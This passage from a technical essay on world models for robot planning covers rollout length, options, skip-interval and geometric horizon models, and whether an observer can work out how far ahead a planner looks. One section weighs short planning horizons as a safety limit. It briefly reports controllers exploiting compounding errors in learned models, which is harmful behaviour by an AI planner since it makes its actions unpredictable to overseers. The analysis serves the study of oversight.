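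The *plannable range* measures how far ahead a model can guide a planner. It is the largest tested target distance at which the model ranked the expert's next five actions, on average, above at least 90% of 100 random sequences. With five-step rollouts, the range was five to ten steps, depending on which pre-trained encoder the model used. The expert needed 16 to 53 steps to finish the tasks.

Reducing prediction error did not extend this short range. A predictor 81 times larger made better predictions, but its range was the same. Extending the training rollouts from five steps to twenty also made no difference. Finally, Alrasheed and colleagues replaced the learned model with the simulator, which predicts every outcome perfectly. Using five-step rollouts, the planner succeeded in 92% of trials when targets were five steps ahead, but only 41% when they were twenty steps ahead. With the learned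 model, it succeeded in 40% at twenty steps, so the model's prediction errors made almost no difference at that distance.

Judging a short rollout by its distance from a far-off target can favor the wrong actions. Suppose the robot is in the office and the loading bay is directly below. The robot has to walk away from the bay to reach the stairs, but a planner that predicts only the next few steps and rewards closeness will keep it where it is. Something similar happened in the drawer-closing task when the target was twenty steps away. The expert's actions scored worse than about three quarters of the random sequences with five-step rollouts, but better than all of them with twenty-step rollouts.

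Longer rollouts generally helped, even though errors built up in them. With twenty-step rollouts, the model ranked the expert's actions first in every case on the four tasks tested. With thirty-step rollouts, it still usually distinguished them from moderately altered copies. When the planner controlled the arm with only a picture of the finished task as its goal, lengthening the rollouts from five steps to thirty raised success from 30% to 47% with the same amount of computation. With six times as much computation, success reached 52%.

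Giving the planner a series of subgoals, each five steps ahead, worked even better. With five-step rollouts, it then succeeded in 76% of trials. The subgoals came from an expert's solution to the same task, which a robot would not normally have. Hierarchical planners use a coarse world model to produce such subgoals themselves.

Prediction error may still have some effect. On eight tasks with targets twenty steps away, lengthening rollouts from five steps to twenty raised success from 17% to 37% with the learned model and from 4% to 55% with the simulator. Prediction error may explain some of that difference, but the two planners also measured distance differently, one between encoded images and the other between true positions. The scoring method clearly matters, because with five-step rollouts the learned model did better than the simulator, which predicts perfectly.

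In *Predictive but Not Plannable*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem. Two latent states can be close together even though the robot can't get from one to the other in the time available, for instance because there is a wall between them. A planner that minimizes latent distance will then aim for shortcuts that don't exist. They trained LeWorldModel to estimate whether one state is reachable from another within a given number of steps, and its success rate on the Wall task rose from 53% to 84%. They also trained it on longer predictions at the same time, so better prediction may account for part of the improvement.

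All of this evidence comes from planners that score a rollout by its distance from a target. A good terminal value function could in principle guide a short rollout towards a distant goal, as it did for the vehicle that avoided the puddle. But when Alrasheed and colleagues tried scoring functions learned from demonstrations, these worked no better than plain distance. For the planners they studied, the main obstacle was that rollouts were too short, partly because of fear of compounding errors.

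### How far error served as a safety limit

Short rollouts have the same effect whatever the reason for them. Compounding error discouraged developers from planning further ahead, so it gave people some of what Holtman wanted, at least for planners without a terminal value function.

However, prediction error limits a plan's accuracy, not its length. Unlike Holtman's agent, an agent with an unreliable model can still imagine a thousand steps and then act on a false prediction of the result. It may be worse at carrying out long projects, but it can still start them, and its mistakes can themselves be dangerous. Somalwar and colleagues note that researchers have seen controllers exploit the compounding errors of learned models, so a stronger search may make the agent's behaviour less predictable.

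Prediction error would also have been a poor limit on planning because nobody knew how far ahead a model could predict before it became unreliable. That point depends on how sensitive the world is to small differences, so the same model may be reliable for minutes when a robot is in an empty corridor but for only a second when it is picking up a cup. Alrasheed and colleagues' planner could benefit from thirty-step rollouts even though its model had trained on only five steps. Error would therefore not have kept that planner's horizon short if its developers had changed a setting.

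Developers have good reasons to change this limit, since longer rollouts and closer subgoals make robots more successful at ordinary tasks. Jumps help by shortening the chain of predictions. Some obstacles remain, including events that no model can foresee and the difficulty of learning long predictions, though developers have considerable control over the second. When Li and colleagues trained DPWM on sequences of up to 50 steps, its error rose sharply beyond 50, but when they raised the maximum to 100, it stayed accurate up to 200 steps on the humanoid and the cheetah.

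## How long a jump lasts: fixed, supplied and self-chosen intervals

We could calculate how much time the office robot's plan covers only because we knew how long each jump lasts. In some jumpy models, the developer fixes the length of a jump. In others, the length depends on when a behaviour finishes or on which future moment is easiest to predict, and the model may not represent that length.

Imagine an observer who can read a model's code, settings and weights and run it on any input, but who has no recordings of the environment. How much this observer can work out about the length of a jump depends on how the model learned to jump. (A later section covers models that draw the length at random from a known distribution.)

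### Fixed strides

In the simplest jumpy model, every jump covers the same number of primitive steps, called the *stride*. If the developer trains it on pairs of states eight primitive steps apart, $n$ jumps cover $8n$ primitive steps. In a stack of models, the strides multiply. If one model covers five primitive steps per prediction and a coarser model covers four of those predictions at once, each coarse step covers 20 primitive steps, or five seconds for the office robot.

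Fixed intervals are common. In *Adaptive Skip Intervals*, Neitz, Parascandolo and colleagues (2018) mention earlier "jumpy" models that skip a set number of time steps to save computation. They also note that agents learning to play Atari games usually use a constant frame skip of four.

The observer can look up the stride in the training settings and multiply to get the duration. Without the settings, the stride can be hard to determine, because a network that takes one state and returns another has the same form of input and output whether its training pairs were 8 or 80 steps apart. If the network also takes every primitive action within the jump as input, as LeWorldModel does, the observer can count the actions.

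### Options: behaviours that run until they finish

Many useful behaviours have no fixed length. Opening a door takes longer if the handle is stiff. Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, call a behaviour of this kind an *option* and define it by three parts:

- an *initiation set*, the states in which the agent can start the option
- a policy, which picks the primitive actions while the option runs
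- a *termination condition* $\beta$, which gives the probability that the option ends in each state it reaches

An option for opening doors, for example, can start wherever there is a door. Its policy is to reach for the knob, grasp it and turn it, and its termination condition is met when the door is open. A primitive action is an option that always ends after one step.

An agent that chooses among options makes decisions at irregular intervals, a setting formally called a *semi-Markov decision process*. Sutton and colleagues show that adding any fixed set of options to a Markov decision process produces one. Each option and starting state then has a well-defined probability $p(s',k)$ that the option ends in state $s'$ after exactly $k$ primitive steps. Together, these probabilities are enough to compute the jump's average length, its range, or the chance that it takes more than an hour.

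However, the standard model of an option keeps only a weighted sum of them:

$$p^{o}_{ss'} = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{k}\, p(s',k).$$

Here $s$ is the starting state, $o$ is the option and $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The result combines the chance of ending in $s'$ with a penalty for delay. A second part of the model, $r^o_s$, predicts the discounted reward collected on the way. *Multi-Time Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Precup and Sutton, 1997) describes such models as focused on what will happen rather than when.

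A planner doesn't need to know when, because the discount is already in the sum. If $V(s')$ is the value of the state where the option ends, the value of choosing the option is

$$r^{o}_{s} + \sum_{s'} p^{o}_{ss'}\,V(s').$$

Sutton and colleagues tested this in a grid of four rooms, with options that take the agent from anywhere in a room to one of its two exits. When the goal was in a doorway, two rounds of planning produced an optimal policy for the whole grid. With primitive moves, each round extended the region with accurate values by only one cell. The planner never used an option's number of moves as a separate quantity.

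### How the sum hides the duration

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9, as in the four-room test, and the robot has two options for getting through a door. The careful one always works and takes 10 primitive steps. The hasty one takes 3 steps but works only 47.8% of the time. The model's entries for the far side of the door are

$$1 \times 0.9^{10} \approx 0.349 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.478 \times 0.9^{3} \approx 0.349.$$

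An observer who sees only this entry can't distinguish a reliable ten-step jump from an unreliable three-step one.

The rest of the model helps the observer recover how long each option lasts. Suppose the hasty option also takes 3 steps when it fails, leaving the robot on the near side. That adds a second entry of $0.522 \times 0.9^3 \approx 0.380$. The two entries sum to 0.729, which is $0.9^3$, so the observer can tell that the option lasts three steps. The careful option's only entry is $0.9^{10}$, so it lasts ten steps.

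This method relies on every run taking the same time. Another option might always get the robot through the door, but take 4 steps in 53.1% of runs and 400 in the rest, when somebody has to come and unlock it. The short runs contribute $0.531 \times 0.9^4 \approx 0.349$ and the long ones practically nothing, because $0.9^{400}$ is less than a billionth of a billionth. The entry is the same as the careful option's, but the average duration is about 190 steps instead of 10.

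The observer can still compute a bound. Because $\gamma^k$ is a convex function of $k$, the average duration satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[k] \;\ge\; \frac{\ln \sum_{s'} p^{o}_{ss'}}{\ln \gamma}.$$

This is a lower bound, but limiting how far ahead an agent plans requires an upper bound. The discount factor makes long delays contribute almost nothing to the sum, so the sum doesn't put an upper bound on the average.

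*Temporally Abstract Partial Models* (Khetarpal, Ahmed and colleagues, 2021) defines the probability of reaching an end state separately from the expected discount on the way there. With both numbers, the observer could tell the careful option (1 and 0.349) from the hasty one (0.478 and 0.349), but not from the option that sometimes takes 400 steps. A second model of the same options with a discount factor of 0.99 would also separate these, since its entry would be 0.904 for the careful option and 0.519 for the one that sometimes takes 400 steps.

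The agent has the durations while it learns. In one learning method that Sutton and colleagues describe, it counts the steps $k$ in each completed run and discounts the value of the end state by $\gamma^k$. The count is lost only when the model sums over all possible durations.

Even the full distribution $p(s',k)$ would only describe options that run to completion. Sutton and colleagues also show that an agent can do better than planned by interrupting an option when switching to another has become more valuable, so jumps can be shorter in practice than in the model.

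*Multi-time Models for Temporally Abstract Planning*, by Precup and Sutton, gives a more general definition that also covers fixed strides. It assigns a weight $w_t$ to each moment $t$ of a possible future. The weights add up to 1 and depend only on the states visited so far. Putting all the weight on step $n$ gives a fixed-stride model, and putting it all on the moment when a behaviour ends gives an option model. With a fixed stride, the entries always sum to $\gamma^n$, so the observer can recover $n$ exactly.

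### Jumping to whatever is easiest to predict

In an option model, a behaviour the agent already has determines how long a jump lasts. Training can also leave open which future moment a prediction should describe.

Neitz and colleagues use the example of a ball that falls into a funnel. The way it bounces around inside depends on tiny differences in how it entered, but it always comes out at the bottom. Somebody who only wants to know where the ball will land can skip the bouncing. Their method, *adaptive skip intervals*, trains a model to do this:

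1. The model takes one video frame and predicts a later one, without specifying which.
2. A training program compares the prediction with each of the next $H$ real frames and selects the one that fits best.
3. Training reduces the difference between the prediction and the selected frame.
4. The next prediction starts from that point in the video.

Early in training, the program often selects a frame at random so that the model doesn't settle on a poor choice too soon. An $H$ of around 20 frames worked best.

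The trained model jumped straight from a ball entering a funnel to the ball leaving it. The test was to predict which of five platforms the ball would land on after falling through several rows of obstacles. After training on 500 recorded falls, the model was more accurate than models with fixed strides and needed fewer predictions.

The model outputs a picture but not the number of frames it has jumped. The only known limit is that training never matched a prediction with a frame more than $H$ frames ahead. If $H$ is 20, five jumps could cover anywhere from 5 to 100 frames. The upper figure comes from the training procedure, and nothing in the model enforces it in a new situation.

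Jayaraman, Ebert and colleagues (2018), in *Time-Agnostic Prediction*, developed a similar method at about the same time. If $G(c)$ is the frame that the model predicts from the input $c$, and $x_t$ is the real frame at time $t$, training minimizes the error against the closest match:

$$\mathcal{L}(G) = \min_{t}\; \mathcal{E}\big(G(c),\, x_t\big).$$

Their example is a bottle of water laid on its side. The water's surface is flat, then turbulent, then flat again. Nobody can predict the exact shape of the waves, but it is easy to predict that the water will settle. They consider it an advantage that the predictions have no timestamp, because the model's task is easier when it doesn't have to learn when things happen.

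The model may learn to predict the very next frame every time, since little has changed by then. Jayaraman and colleagues let the developer counter this with a preference $w(t)$ that increases with time. The training program selects the frame with the smallest $\mathcal{E}_t / w(t)$, so a later frame can be chosen even if it fits slightly worse. The preference encourages longer jumps but doesn't set the length of any particular jump.

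An observer with recordings could repeat the matching to find which real frame a prediction most resembles. Jayaraman and colleagues did this for a simulated robot arm that picks up an object and puts it down over 20 frames. The model saw the first and last frames and predicted one in between. The best match was at frame 8 on average, with a spread of about 6 frames either way. But a comparison model trained on a fixed target time also had a spread of nearly 5 frames, so some of the variation comes from the matching, because an imperfect prediction can resemble the wrong frame.

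### Jumping to the next surprise or change

*Episodic Memory for Learning Subjective-Timescale Models* (Zakharov, Crosby and Fountas, 2020) uses nearly the opposite rule, ending each jump at a moment that is hard to predict. An agent first explores a simulated arena with an ordinary one-step model. Whenever that model's prediction differs from what the agent observes by more than a set threshold, the agent stores the moment as a memory. A second model then learns to predict each memory from the one before.

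The idea comes from research on human time perception, in which a walk through a busy city seems longer than one through an empty field. The trained model similarly predicted far ahead when nothing was nearby and in small steps when the agent was close to an object. Over 100,000 steps, the agent collected more reward than one that replanned after every action with the one-step model, and it used less than half the computing time.

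Each stored memory includes all the actions up to the next memory, so the training data contain the length of every jump. The second model receives only a summary of these actions, the angle between the agent's starting position and its position at the next memory. An observer would therefore need the training data, not just the model, to look up how long jumps from similar scenes had lasted.

Gumbsch, Sajid and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Hierarchical World Models with Adaptive Temporal Abstractions from Discrete Latent Dynamics*, present a system called THICK that does keep the duration. Part of its latent state, the *context*, is subject to a penalty during training whenever it changes, so it stays constant most of the time. A jump that starts at time $t$ ends at the next change of context $c$ (or when the task ends):

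$$\tau(t) = \min\{\tau > t : c_\tau \neq c_{\tau-1}\}.$$

In a simulated dungeon, the context changed when the agent picked up a key or opened a door. In a task where a robot arm had to open a door, it changed when the arm grabbed the handle. The coarse model predicts the situation and the action just before the change, and the fine model uses them to predict the new context.

The coarse model also predicts the elapsed time $\tau(t) - t$, which the planner needs to discount rewards that come after the jump. An option model accounts for this delay in its transition weights, but THICK outputs it separately, so the observer can add up the predicted durations of all the jumps in a plan. A later section discusses how reliable such outputs are.

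The penalty on context changes determines how long the jumps are. Gumbsch and colleagues chose its strength separately for each group of tasks, with values from 1 to 25. A stronger penalty generally leads to fewer changes and so longer jumps, so a developer can increase it to make a plan cover more time without adding imagined steps.

### Models trained only to get values right

The models so far all predict something that could happen in the environment, even if they leave out when. Silver, van Hasselt and colleagues (2017), in *The Predictron*, drop this requirement as well. Their system learns to estimate future reward by running an internal model for up to 16 steps. Each internal step produces a new internal state, a reward, a discount and a value for everything still to come. After one step, the system's estimate is

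$$g^{1} = r^{1} + \gamma^{1} v^{1},$$

where the superscripts count internal steps. Longer rollouts nest this formula inside itself. Training compares only the resulting estimates with the rewards that actually follow, so the internal states don't have to resemble anything real. Silver and colleagues write that internal steps have "no necessary connection" to time steps in the environment. One step could take the agent to the end of a corridor.

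A step's internal discount is not a reliable measure of how long the step lasts, because different discounts can produce the same estimate. Suppose the correct estimate is 0.4 and the internal reward is zero. The model can reach 0.4 with a discount of 0.8 and a value of 0.5, or with a discount of 0.5 and a value of 0.8, and training does not favor either. If the environment's discount factor is 0.98, the first discount would correspond to about 11 primitive steps and the second to about 34.

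The experiments show that the number of internal steps can be only loosely related to the amount of time they cover. In one test, the system predicted the path that a simple rule would produce through a maze of 13 by 13 squares. It built the path piece by piece from the starting point, often adding several moves in one internal step, and needed only two internal steps for an easy path. In a simulated game of pool, it used different numbers of internal steps for different kinds of event. For most kinds, the number was correlated with how far ahead the system predicted, but it still varied a lot between inputs.

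The predictions were useful even without a clock. When Silver and colleagues used them to choose among 256 possible shots, the simulated player pocketed 27 balls in 50 games, compared with 10 for an equally deep conventional network.

If a model predicts values instead of observations, an observer may be unable to compute how long a jump lasts. Recordings may not help, because an internal state may not match any real moment. A developer can avoid the problem by tying each internal step to a real event. Neitz and colleagues cite the *value prediction network* (2017), which also predicts values but ends each step when an option ends.

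### Waiting at a door

All of these models have difficulty when the length of a jump is unpredictable in principle. Suppose the office robot is waiting at a door that has a 2% chance of opening at each primitive step. The average wait is 50 steps, or 12.5 seconds, but 13% of waits last more than 100 steps.

A model with a fixed stride of 20 gets the time exactly right, but it can't predict the outcome with certainty. The door will be open by the end of the first jump in 33% of cases. If the model returns a single picture and minimizes squared error, its best prediction is a blurred mix of an open and a closed door.

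An option that waits until the door opens has the reverse problem, because its outcome is certain but its duration isn't. Its model has a single entry, $0.02\gamma/(1-0.98\gamma)$. The table shows the duration this entry would imply if every wait took the same time.

| Discount factor | Entry in the model | Calculated duration | True average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.153 | 18 steps | 50 steps |
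| 0.99 | 0.664 | 41 steps | 50 steps |
| 0.999 | 0.952 | 49 steps | 50 steps |

The calculation underestimates the wait most when the discount factor is low. Long waits are therefore hardest to detect in the models of agents that give little weight to the distant future.

With adaptive skip intervals, even the training program may not be able to assign a length to a jump. In 67% of cases the door is still closed after 20 frames, so a picture of a closed door matches every frame in the window equally well, and the jump could count as anything from 1 to 20 frames. The easiest prediction here is also the very next frame, a risk that Jayaraman and colleagues try to reduce by preferring later frames. This problem doesn't arise with the funnel or the water bottle, because something keeps moving until the moment that is easy to predict.

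The surprise rule handles the door more naturally. The one-step model predicts that the door will stay closed, so its opening is a surprise and ends the jump. But the robot has not moved in the meantime, so the angle between its starting and final positions is meaningless, and the model has no other information about how long the robot waited.

THICK would probably end the jump at the same moment, if its context registers the door. Its elapsed-time prediction could at best match a typical wait. If it learned to predict 50 steps, that would be right on average but far too short for some waits. The Predictron might skip the wait and return a value that already accounts for the delay.

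Some of this uncertainty comes from the door itself, and no model can remove it, but a developer can limit how long the robot waits. The options described so far can't include such a limit because they are *Markov* options, whose termination depends only on the current state. If the door never opened, the robot would wait forever. Klissarov and colleagues give a related example: a ready-made skill for opening doors fails because a stuck door needs an unusual push and jiggle.

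Sutton and colleagues therefore also allow *semi-Markov* options, which can depend on everything that has happened since they started, including how many steps have passed. The robot could wait until the door opens or 200 primitive steps have passed, and would give up in about 2% of cases. The observer could read this limit from the termination condition and conclude that five such waits take at most 1,000 primitive steps.

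## Jumps of random length: geometric horizon models

An option ends when the agent reaches a suitable state. In what Farebrother and colleagues call jumpy world models, the length of a jump is random and doesn't depend on the state. After every primitive step, the jump ends with a probability set by the developer. An observer can therefore calculate the average length of a jump, but not the length of any particular one.

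### The state at a random moment

Suppose the office robot follows a fixed policy that takes it to the loading bay. The model predicts where the robot will be after a random number of primitive steps, with each step having a 1% chance of being the last one counted. The robot keeps moving after that step.

If $\gamma$ is the chance of silence at each step (here 0.99), the probability that the bell first rings at step $k$ is

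$$P(T=k) = \gamma^{k-1}(1-\gamma).$$

This is a *geometric distribution*, which gives *geometric horizon models* their name. Thakoor, Rowland and colleagues (2022) introduced the name in *Generalised Policy Improvement with Geometric Policy Composition*, where they also state that $T$ must be independent of the robot's path. The table shows how long such jumps last.

| $\gamma$ | Average jump | Median jump | Length exceeded by about one jump in twenty |
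|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 | 28 |
| 0.98 | 50 | 35 | 148 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 298 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 2,994 |

With a discount factor of 0.99, the office robot's average jump takes 25 seconds, and one in twenty takes more than 74 seconds. About 10% of jumps last ten steps or fewer, and the most likely length is one step.

The distribution of the state at the bell is called the *successor measure*. For a policy $\pi$ that starts in state $s$ with action $a$, it gives any set of states $X$ the probability

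$$m^{\pi}_{\gamma}(X \mid s,a) = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty} P(T=k)\,\Pr(S_k\in X),$$

where $S_k$ is the state that the policy reaches $k$ steps after this start.

A geometric horizon model is a generative model of this distribution. Each run returns one possible state, and repeated runs return different ones.

The symbol $\gamma$ is the discount factor from earlier sections. Giving a reward $k$ steps further away a weight of $\gamma^k$ has the same effect, on average, as collecting it only if the bell has stayed silent for those $k$ steps. The value of a policy is therefore the average reward at the bell, multiplied by the average length of a jump:

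$$Q^{\pi}_{\gamma}(s,a) = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(S^{+})\big], \qquad S^{+}\sim m^{\pi}_{\gamma}(\cdot\mid s,a).$$

If each step in the loading bay earns a reward of 1 and 30% of the sampled states lie there, the value at a discount factor of 0.99 is 30. Janner, Mordatch and Levine introduced these models as *γ-models* in *Generative Temporal Difference Learning for Infinite-Horizon Prediction* (2020). They calculate that a one-step model would need a 299-step rollout to cover 95% of the discount weight at 0.99.

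### Learning long jumps from single steps

The obvious way to train such a model is to run the policy, wait for the bell and record the state. That would take fresh recordings for every policy. Janner and colleagues instead use a Bellman equation, which describes a long prediction in terms of one real step and another prediction:

$$m^{\pi}_{\gamma}(\cdot\mid s,a) = (1-\gamma)\,P(\cdot\mid s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[m^{\pi}_{\gamma}(\cdot\mid S',A')\big].$$

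$S'$ is the next state and $A'$ is the action that the policy picks there. Either the bell rings after this step, or it stays silent and the robot faces the same lottery again from $S'$. Training needs only single recorded transitions, and these can come from a different policy:

1. Take a recorded state, the action taken there and the state that followed.
2. With probability $1-\gamma$, use the state that followed as the training target.
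3. Otherwise, let the model generate a target by predicting from the state that followed, with the action that $\pi$ would choose there.
4. Adjust the model so that its predictions from the original state resemble the target.

Using the model's own output as a target is called *bootstrapping*. At a discount factor of 0.99, 99% of the targets come from the model, so its mistakes feed back into its training. Janner and colleagues describe a trade-off. With longer jumps, the agent chains fewer predictions when it plans, but errors build up during training instead, and no choice of discount factor removes them entirely.

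For some years, this problem kept jumps fairly short. Janner and colleagues tested two kinds of generative network on small systems such as a pendulum. For control, they used jumps averaging five steps, followed by a terminal value function, and their agent learned about twice as fast as a standard agent without a model. *Temporal Difference Flows* (Farebrother, Pirotta and colleagues, 2025) reports that existing methods struggled to predict accurately beyond 20 to 50 steps, and that its method extended this range more than fivefold.

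The model uses *flow matching*, a technique also used in image generators. It starts with a vector of random noise and moves the vector in small steps until it becomes a state. A network computes the velocity at each step. In training, if the target is a known state, the network learns the direction of the straight line from the noise to that state.

The loss has two parts, weighted as in the Bellman equation. The part with weight $1-\gamma$ uses the straight line to the recorded next state. The part with weight $\gamma$ uses a slowly updated copy of the network. The copy starts generating a prediction from the next state, and the network learns to match the copy's velocity at a random point along the path the copy follows. A simpler version would let the copy finish its prediction and then draw a new line to the result. Farebrother and colleagues attribute most of their improvement to following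 the existing path instead, which lowers the variance of the training signal.

The 2026 planner uses 20 of these increments to turn noise into a state for each jump, whether the jump covers one primitive step or a thousand.

### Making long and short predictions agree

The 2026 model takes the discount factor and a code for the policy as inputs, so a single network can predict for many policies and for jumps that average up to 250 steps. Farebrother and colleagues add a *horizon consistency* loss, which builds long jumps partly from shorter ones, because long jumps are the hardest to learn.

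Let $\beta$ be a discount factor smaller than $\gamma$. After one real step, there are three possible targets:

- the recorded next state, with weight $1-\gamma$
- a short jump from there, with weight $\gamma\frac{1-\gamma}{1-\beta}$
- a short jump followed by a long one, with weight $\gamma\frac{\gamma-\beta}{1-\beta}$

For a long jump that averages 200 steps ($\gamma = 0.995$) and a short one that averages 50 ($\beta = 0.98$), the weights are 0.005, 0.249 and 0.746. With ordinary bootstrapping, a long prediction depends on a chain averaging about 200 stages, each one real step long. With the consistency loss, the average falls to about four stages, because each can also cover a short jump.

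The model generates the state between the short jump and the long one, so an error in that state makes the target wrong. Farebrother and colleagues therefore apply the loss to only a quarter of each training batch in their maze tasks, and to a smaller share in their other tasks.

They trained models with and without the consistency loss and compared the predictions with real runs of the policies. They measured the difference by the *earth mover's distance*, which is how far, on average, the points in one cloud would have to move to turn it into the other. At a discount factor of 0.995, the consistency loss reduced this distance for every policy and environment, by up to about a third. Fewer of the predicted paths went through walls.

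Yet planning success rose by only about 5% in relative terms. Farebrother and colleagues explain that their plans mostly use jumps of 50 to 100 steps, and the model was already accurate enough at that range to rank the candidates. Alrasheed and colleagues also found that better predictions barely improved their robot-arm planner, but for a different reason.

In *Imagining Goals with Geometric Horizon Models for Policy Generalization*, Lawson, Sreenivas and colleagues (2026) replace the model's short jump with a real later state from the same recording. They tested this in a maze where the recordings covered at most four cells, and compared the predictions with longer recordings the model had not seen. As the average jump grew from 100 steps, the errors of one-step rollouts and the ordinary flow method rose quickly. The mixed method had the smallest error. A model trained only on real later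 states, without bootstrapping, could not predict anything beyond the end of a short recording.

Lawson and colleagues use their model's predictions as practice goals for a policy that learns by imitation, not for planning. This teaches the policy to head for places that no single recording connects to its starting point. Average success over four mazes rose from 31% to 79%, and success in the largest rose from 0% to 54%. The model only supplied distant states and didn't estimate how long it takes to reach them.

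### Chaining policies into a plan

A plan in this framework is a sequence of policies that serve as macro-actions, such as "go to the stairs", "go down" and "go to the loading bay". At every primitive step, the agent switches from policy $k$ to the next one with probability $\alpha_k$, and it never leaves the last policy. Thakoor and colleagues call this a *geometric switching policy*.

A jump under policy $k$ can now end because the overall bell rings or because the agent switches. It continues only if neither happens, which has probability

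$$\beta_k = \gamma(1-\alpha_k).$$

The planner gives the model a discount factor for each jump. It samples a state under the first policy, jumps from there under the second, and so on. It then takes a weighted sum of the rewards at the sampled states.

Let $c_k$ be the probability that jump $k$ ends in a switch and not with the overall bell:

$$c_k = \frac{\gamma-\beta_k}{1-\beta_k}.$$

The weight $w_k$ is the probability that every earlier jump ends in a switch and jump $k$ ends with the bell. The weights and the estimated value of the plan are

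$$w_k = c_1 c_2 \cdots c_{k-1}\,(1-c_k), \qquad \hat{Q} = \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\sum_{k=1}^{n} w_k\, r(S_k^{+}).$$

Suppose the overall discount factor is 0.999 and the first two policies have $\beta = 0.99$. While the robot is heading for the stairs, there is a 1% chance at each step that the jump ends. In one case out of ten the overall bell has rung, and in the other nine the robot switches, so $c_1 = 0.9$. The second policy has the same odds, and the last one never switches, so $c_2 = 0.9$ and $c_3 = 0$. The weights are therefore

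$$w_1 = 1-0.9 = 0.1, \qquad w_2 = 0.1\times 0.9 = 0.09, \qquad w_3 = 1\times 0.9\times 0.9 = 0.81.$$

If the three sampled states are a corridor, the lobby and the loading bay, and only the bay has a reward, the plan's estimated value from this sample is $1{,}000 \times 0.81 = 810$. The planner averages many such estimates, which are correct on average if the model is exact.

The last policy gets most of the weight because it runs for most of the time. The three jumps average 100, 100 and 1,000 primitive steps, or five minutes in total for the office robot.

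Farebrother and colleagues generalized two earlier versions of this calculation. Janner and colleagues chained jumps of a single policy and showed how to weight them to imitate one longer jump. Thakoor and colleagues allowed different policies but gave them all the same switching probability. In practice they used four policies, chained two at a time, with jumps that averaged five or ten steps. The 2026 planner lets the switching probabilities differ, chains up to 24 policies, and uses a model whose jumps can be 25 times as long.

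Its base policies each take a target state as input, so choosing a policy means choosing a subgoal. One planning cycle in the mazes goes like this:

1. The model predicts where the policy that aims at the final goal would be after one jump, after another, and so on. These predicted states become a list of candidate subgoals.
2. The planner draws 256 such lists.
3. It estimates the value of following the policies for each list, using the weights above.
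4. The agent takes the first action of the best plan, observes the new state and plans again.

The agent replans after every primitive step, so the random switches occur only in the planning calculation. Replanning every five steps instead takes less computation and usually works nearly as well, but a few combinations of policy and task then fail badly.

The developer sets the average length of each jump. For most policies in the mazes, the averages were 50, 50, 100, 100 and 200 primitive steps, so five jumps covered 500 steps on average. In theory, the last jump should use the overall discount factor of 0.999, which gives an average of 1,000 steps. Farebrother and colleagues used 200, presumably because they had trained the model only on averages up to 250.

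### The 2026 experiments

Farebrother and colleagues tested the planner on OGBench, a benchmark in which agents learn from fixed recordings and then have to reach goals in simulation. In three mazes of increasing size, a four-legged robot has to walk to a given place. In four other environments, a robot arm has to move one to four cubes into position. Each environment has five tasks, for a total of 35.

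They trained five types of base policy and tested each both alone and inside the planner. The table shows success rates for two of them. *Plain imitation* copies recorded actions that led to the goal. *Hierarchical imitation* uses one policy to choose a subgoal and another to reach it. The last two columns show HIQL and SHARSA, earlier methods that also train a high-level policy to choose subgoals or skills.

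| Environment | Plain imitation: alone → planned | Hierarchical imitation: alone → planned | HIQL | SHARSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 49% → 85% | 94% → 94% | 96% | 91% |
| Large maze | 18% → 73% | 78% → 92% | 91% | 88% |
| Giant maze | 0% → 3% | 42% → 79% | 65% | 56% |
| 1 cube | 90% → 99% | 80% → 97% | 15% | 70% |
| 2 cubes | 15% → 97% | 76% → 77% | 6% | 60% |
| 3 cubes | 9% → 92% | 64% → 83% | 3% | 50% |
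| 4 cubes | 0% → 76% | 24% → 67% | 0% | 9% |

A policy trained by plain imitation can move one cube but almost never four. When used with the planner, though, it does better on the multi-cube tasks than the more sophisticated policy. A policy that scores low on a long task can therefore still be useful as part of a plan, and an evaluator who tested only the policies would badly underestimate the system.

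The giant maze is the main exception. Three of the five policy types never succeeded there on their own, and the planner raised their success rates to between 1% and 3%. A planner that recombines existing behaviours presumably can't help much if none of them reliably reaches even the next subgoal.

To measure how much the jumps contribute, Farebrother and colleagues also trained a one-step model with the same network architecture and training method. On the long tasks, planning with the jumpy model was about three times as successful as planning with the one-step model, a relative improvement of 201%. It also did 89% better than using the jumpy model only to choose a single policy for the rest of the task. So both the long jumps and the ability to chain them seem to matter.

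The 201% figure probably overstates the effect of jumping itself. The one-step planner considered only actions that the base policy for the final goal would suggest, and it had no terminal value function, unlike the planner in Banerjee and colleagues' simulated vehicle. A one-step planner with a terminal value function might have come closer to the jumpy planner.

### Working out when a sampled state occurs

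The discount factor is an input to the model, so an observer who can read the planner's settings knows the intended distribution of jump lengths. The standard model of an option provides less information. However, a trained model may not match its setting. At a discount factor of 0.998, where jumps should average 500 steps, the model without the consistency loss failed to reproduce the most distant states in the giant maze, so the jumps it predicted were shorter than the setting implied.

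An individual jump, however, has no stopping time that an observer could look up, because the model turns noise directly into a state. Janner and colleagues acknowledge that predictions "do not come paired with an associated timestep" and argue that decisions don't require one. A planner that maximizes discounted reward needs only to know how often each state appears among the samples.

Chung, Lee and Oh (2026), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning with Universal Horizon Models*, instead give the model the number of steps as an input, so an observer can read the length of every jump. The model learns by similar bootstrapping, in which its prediction $n+1$ steps ahead from one state has to match its prediction $n$ steps ahead from the next state.

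This did not reduce performance. Chung and colleagues used both kinds of model to train value functions, with jumps that averaged about five to ten steps. Agents trained with the universal model succeeded in 55% of trials on standard OGBench tasks and 22% on long ones, compared with 48% and 16% for the geometric model. Chung and colleagues also capped the universal model's longest jumps, which helped in separate tests, so the cap may account for some of the difference. They did not test the universal model in a planner that chains policies.

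An observer can still learn something about timing from a geometric model by looking at many samples and, as with option models, comparing two discount factors. Suppose the robot always reaches the loading bay at step 200 and stays there. The share of samples in the bay is 13.5% at a discount factor of 0.99 ($0.99^{199}$) and 1.8% at 0.98. If the robot instead arrived in a single step 13.5% of the time and otherwise never, the share would be 13.5% at both discount factors.

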